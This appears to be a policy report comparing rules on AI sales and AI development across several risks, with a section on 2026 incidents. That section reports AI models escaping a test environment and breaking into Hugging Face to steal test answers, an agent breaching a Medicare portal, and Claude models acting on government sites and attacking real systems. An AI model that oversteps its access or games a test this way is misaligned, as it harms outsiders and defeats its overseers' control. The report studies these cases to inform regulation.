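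The best development rule is the requirement in Illinois and the European Union that a company get consent before it computes a faceprint. It protects people who object to being in the database at all. But Clearview kept adding faces while regulators and plaintiffs pursued it, so consent works poorly against a company that is willing to fight. The ban on sales should come first, because it removes the incentive to build the collection and a court can check compliance against a customer list. Neither rule would stop a police force from searching its own file of driving licence photographs, so preventing that would take a ban on the use itself.

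### Software attacks by customers of a hosted model

An attacker opens an account, uses the model to find targets and write code or deceptive emails, breaks in, sorts the stolen data and demands a payment. Unlike someone who needs a single dangerous answer, the attacker may ask the model for help at every step, which gives the seller many chances to notice.

A threat report by Anthropic (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Anthropic concludes that AI that helps throughout an attack, letting people with few resources reach more targets faster, is a greater danger than AI that invents new ways to break into software. The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the June export order, which covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would not have affected them. Anthropic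 could report only the misuse it caught, so the cases don't show how much it missed.

A sale rule that banned only attack code would therefore miss much of the help attackers get from models. The seller should have to watch what each account does over weeks, close accounts that behave like attackers, and warn the victims and other sellers. Checking identity matters less, since a government can supply its hackers with convincing papers. In 2025, state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into American government systems. Identity checks are more useful for giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI runs such a programme for cyber security and added Hugging Face to it after OpenAI's own models attacked the company.

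A development rule can require developers to test a model's hacking ability before release. The test shows which models need close supervision of customers, but it can't separate attackers from defenders, because both ask the model to find flaws.

Rules on access are the best fit for the risk of hacking while the strongest models stay on their developers' servers. If the best open-weight models are about three months behind, a hacking ability first sold in January could be free to download by April, and attackers would then no longer need an account. Software companies have to repair their products before that happens, so a developer that finds a new hacking ability in its model should give them access before it sells the model widely.

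### Help with biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus has to learn what to make and how, obtain the genetic material, do the laboratory work and release the result. The AI seller may have only one chance to refuse, because one good answer may be enough. The DNA supplier can also refuse, if the attacker orders the material instead of making it.

Suppose 100 people try to get this far using a hosted model. The model's filter stops 90, and checks on DNA orders stop eight of the remaining ten, so two succeed. If they had all downloaded a model without a filter, the DNA checks alone would stop 80 and 20 would succeed. These figures are only illustrative, and they overstate the combined effect of the two checks, because someone with a genuine laboratory account could pass both. But they show why the DNA check is the better sale rule, since it would work even if the attacker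 had used a textbook instead of a model.

The filter is still worth having, even if it raises many false alarms. The most important development rule is that a model must be tested before anyone publishes its weights, so that a company can keep a dangerous model on its own servers, where a filter still works.

Lawmakers need both kinds of rule here before the first disaster, because a compensation claim would come too late for the victims and many attackers could not pay.

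### Foreign military use

An army can use AI to plan supplies, translate intercepted messages, choose targets or design weapons. It might buy chips and train its own model, download or steal a model's weights, or use a hosted model through a front company.

Most military logistics work looks like ordinary commercial work. A schedule for moving ammunition by rail differs little from one for moving grain, so an output filter would either allow both or block both. Testing a model before release has the same weakness, because the abilities that help an army also help a freight company. The harm depends mostly on who the buyer is, and export licensing is the area of law where regulators have the most experience checking buyers.

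An army has good reason to avoid a model hosted in a rival's country, because the company running it could read the army's requests. For its most sensitive work it would prefer to run a model on its own machines, which requires chips and weights. Requiring licences for chips is therefore more useful than requiring them for chatbot accounts, and it affects far fewer honest users. The requirement should cover rented chips as well as exported ones, which BIS's November rule does only in part. Access controls are still useful against known military suppliers and their subsidiaries.

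A development rule would help mainly by making companies protect their weights from theft, which licensing sales does not prevent. Neither kind of rule keeps an army from using existing open-weight models or models its own country develops. Sale rules suit the risk of military use best, but they can only slow a large country down and raise its costs.

### AI systems that act against their developers' intentions

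In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that protect its public service, in order to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet.

The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI later found that they had used accounts on four other services without permission. It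 found no sign that they had any goal beyond solving the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally, but does not say when.

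A rule on sales would have had little effect. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype and has since shut it down. OpenAI had already begun supplying GPT-5.6 to outside partners, but the tested version lacked the safeguards that customers encounter, so stricter conditions on the public service would not have changed the test.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It had already tried and failed to get private data from another health agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no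 evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Under a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, the agency would have heard nearly four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, so a reporting rule should also require companies to search their logs promptly.

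Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of similar behaviour by Claude models. They ran commands on a server they should not have controlled, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a restriction or a fee, and got round limits on their web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

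In one incident involving a police website, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in a murder case, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the police treated the tip as spam, and that an agent had also partly filled in US visa applications. Anthropic told the governments months afterwards. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose the incidents they knew of and help the organisations affected, but the order gave them no reason to look for more.

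Anthropic described the agent in these two cases as "non-frontier", so a rule limited to the largest models could miss it. A rule that applied to the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover it.

Anthropic had reported more serious incidents earlier in the year, in which Claude attacked real systems during hacking exercises. In September it judged this behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises, did not hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. But when its researchers edited a record of one exercise to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. The Medicare case is also a reason for caution, because that agent had been assigned ordinary research, though it belonged to another company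 and lacked the usual safeguards.

The damage in all these cases was small, and most of the details come from the companies responsible. The cases are still good evidence that a model can harm outsiders with no customer involved. The best development rule would set standards for containing models during tests, and require companies to monitor those tests as they run and quickly notify anyone a model has harmed. OpenAI responded in a similar way, by introducing stricter controls on its systems, which slowed its research, and promising to monitor internal tests more closely.

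### Which laws apply before any sale

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three laws and a federal bill treat models that a company uses only internally. The table shows their treatment of these models as of January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it apply before a sale? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once a company puts the model to work in its own systems | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it reaches the market |
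| California SB 53 | Yes. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every quarter | The state sees summaries, not test data, and cannot verify them |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms, and large developers must also register | The register lists companies but not their internal models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill | In principle. Developers must hand over code, data and weights on request | The main sanction is a ban on release, which does not affect a company that never releases the model |

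The European answer is the least certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its introductory text says that a general-purpose model inside such a system should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model, but they describe the key boundaries as untested.

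The two state laws require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". OpenAI's prototype was undergoing a test, which is arguably neither release nor extensive use, so even these rules on internal use might not have required a review before the test began. A company could also build a prototype, lose control of it and shut it down between two quarterly summaries. The European code fits the Hugging Face case better because it calls for reports of serious cyber security breaches throughout a model's life, including before release.

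Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it has nothing to report until the next summary.

Regulators often need to know what a company is running before they can show that the law applies, but they cannot demand that information until they have shown it. User complaints and independent researchers help expose problems with a public model, but an internal model has neither. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

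They suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. A simpler trigger would be the total computing a company uses to run the model, which is easier to check but a rougher guide to danger. Neither trigger would reliably cover a short test of a new prototype, but a containment duty would. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought such language in the bill after the Hugging Face breach.

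### Whether liability would be enough

An opponent of development rules could say that lawsuits are enough to deal with these incidents. If a company's model breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger can sue, whether or not the company has sold anything. Porcaro argues that American law already has a suitable category, ultrahazardous activities, which remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Whoever chooses to carry out such an activity must pay for the harm. This is a form of strict liability. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who must pay for an injury even after taking precautions. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

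Strict liability has several advantages. It needs no computing threshold or definition of internal use. The company, which knows most about its model, decides which precautions are worth their cost. The victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, which would be difficult when the evidence is in the company's own logs.

But victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, while the Australian agency learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. A company that searched its logs less thoroughly would face fewer lawsuits, so strict liability on its own gives it a reason not to search them.

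The incidents of 2026 would also have produced small awards, because damages are based on the loss caused. A false tip that police threw away as spam caused almost no loss, and the value of the stolen test answers is hard to state. The awards would not have reflected the much larger danger that the incidents revealed.

At the other extreme, a company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a test has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 million, or 5 per cent of the expected harm. It would therefore have too little reason to spend on safety even if courts worked perfectly. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion.

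*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules in Europe after a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. Harm during testing is one of the concerns. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help businesses such as Hugging Face, or anyone harmed by a prototype that never reached the market. These victims would have to rely on each country's general negligence law.

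Strict liability would still be a good addition to development rules because it would compensate people whom a regulator failed to protect. Containment and reporting duties would produce the records those people need to sue. Strict liability would not replace those duties well, because it works best for harms that victims can see and companies can afford to pay for.

### Using both kinds of rule

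A rule on sales can cover companies that a rule on development misses. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers may have trained nothing, so a training-compute threshold would not apply to it, but a rule on selling access would. A rule on sales can also take account of who a customer is and what they have asked for, which no test before release can show.

A development rule can make a sale rule more precise. If tests show which models are good at hacking or biology, the law can require strict customer checks only for those models.

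The power to stop sales can also help enforce a development rule. Kwon and Casper mention the possibility of barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose about $110 million for each day without sales, far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million. But a shutdown would also cut off the company's customers, as happened to Anthropic's in June, so a ban on new releases would be fairer. Neither measure would put much pressure on a company that earned its money from internal use.

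Sales rules and development rules can also work against each other. If the penalty for a dangerous sale depends on what the seller knew, each test that a development rule requires could produce evidence against the seller. A "should have known" standard, like the one in the Data Security Program, would reduce this problem.

Controls on transfers can also interfere with safety work. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two newest models for about two weeks. Any who were testing those models would have had to stop. An export rule should exempt such staff from the start, subject to security checks.

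### How rules on public access can push use inside companies

Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on released models, the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. A company without enough computing power to both serve customers and run its own research agents illustrates the incentive. In the illustrative table, complying with the rules costs $2 billion a year wherever they apply.

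| Rule | Selling access is worth | Internal use is worth | The company will |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $9 billion | Sell access |
| Duties on sales only | $8 billion | $9 billion | Keep the model inside |
| Duties on both | $8 billion | $7 billion | Sell access |

Duties on sales alone change a company's choice between selling AI outputs and developing models, unlike equal duties on both. Real companies do some of each, so duties on sales alone would more often shift how they divide their computing between the two.

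There is no evidence yet that any sale rule has had this effect. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, because of safety rather than regulation. But internal use is clearly valuable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

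A company can be right to keep a model internal, since this denies it to criminals and hostile governments. But as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Kwon and Casper explain that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more power. Some will comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. The people affected by those choices cannot see them.

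Mills also describes a middle course, in which companies would let outsiders benefit from their best models through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company might buy a finished molecule design without sending the model a request. A rule that covered only "access to a model" could miss this sale, so it should also cover services that a developer performs with a model it doesn't offer to the public. Strict liability could encourage the same arrangement. Kahn notes that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, perhaps because a company that must pay for a customer's mistakes would rather do the work itself.

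Kwon and Casper propose requiring the same safety and security measures for internal use as for the release of a comparable model. That would remove most of the incentive to keep a model internal just to avoid the rules. A company would still have to contain its models during tests that come before internal use or release.

The table rates how much a rule at each point could reduce each risk, if the authorities enforced it well. The ratings are judgements. The last column covers measures outside the AI business.

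| Risk | Chips and rented computing | Training and testing | Model weights | Access to a model or database | Outputs and personal data | Outside the AI business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search and mass profiling | Little | Some: consent for faceprints | Little | Strong for face search | Strong: limits on data sales | Strong: warrants and bans on use |
| Software attacks by customers | Little | Some: tests of hacking ability | Some: delay before publication | Strong until open models catch up | Some | Strong: repairing software |
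| Help with biological weapons | Little | Strong: tests before release | Strong, but only before publication | Some: verified laboratories | Some: filters | Strong: checks on DNA orders |
| Foreign military use | Strong, but temporary | Little | Some: protection from theft | Some: checks on ownership | Little | Little |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | Little | Strong: containment and monitoring | Little | Little | Little | Some: liability to victims |
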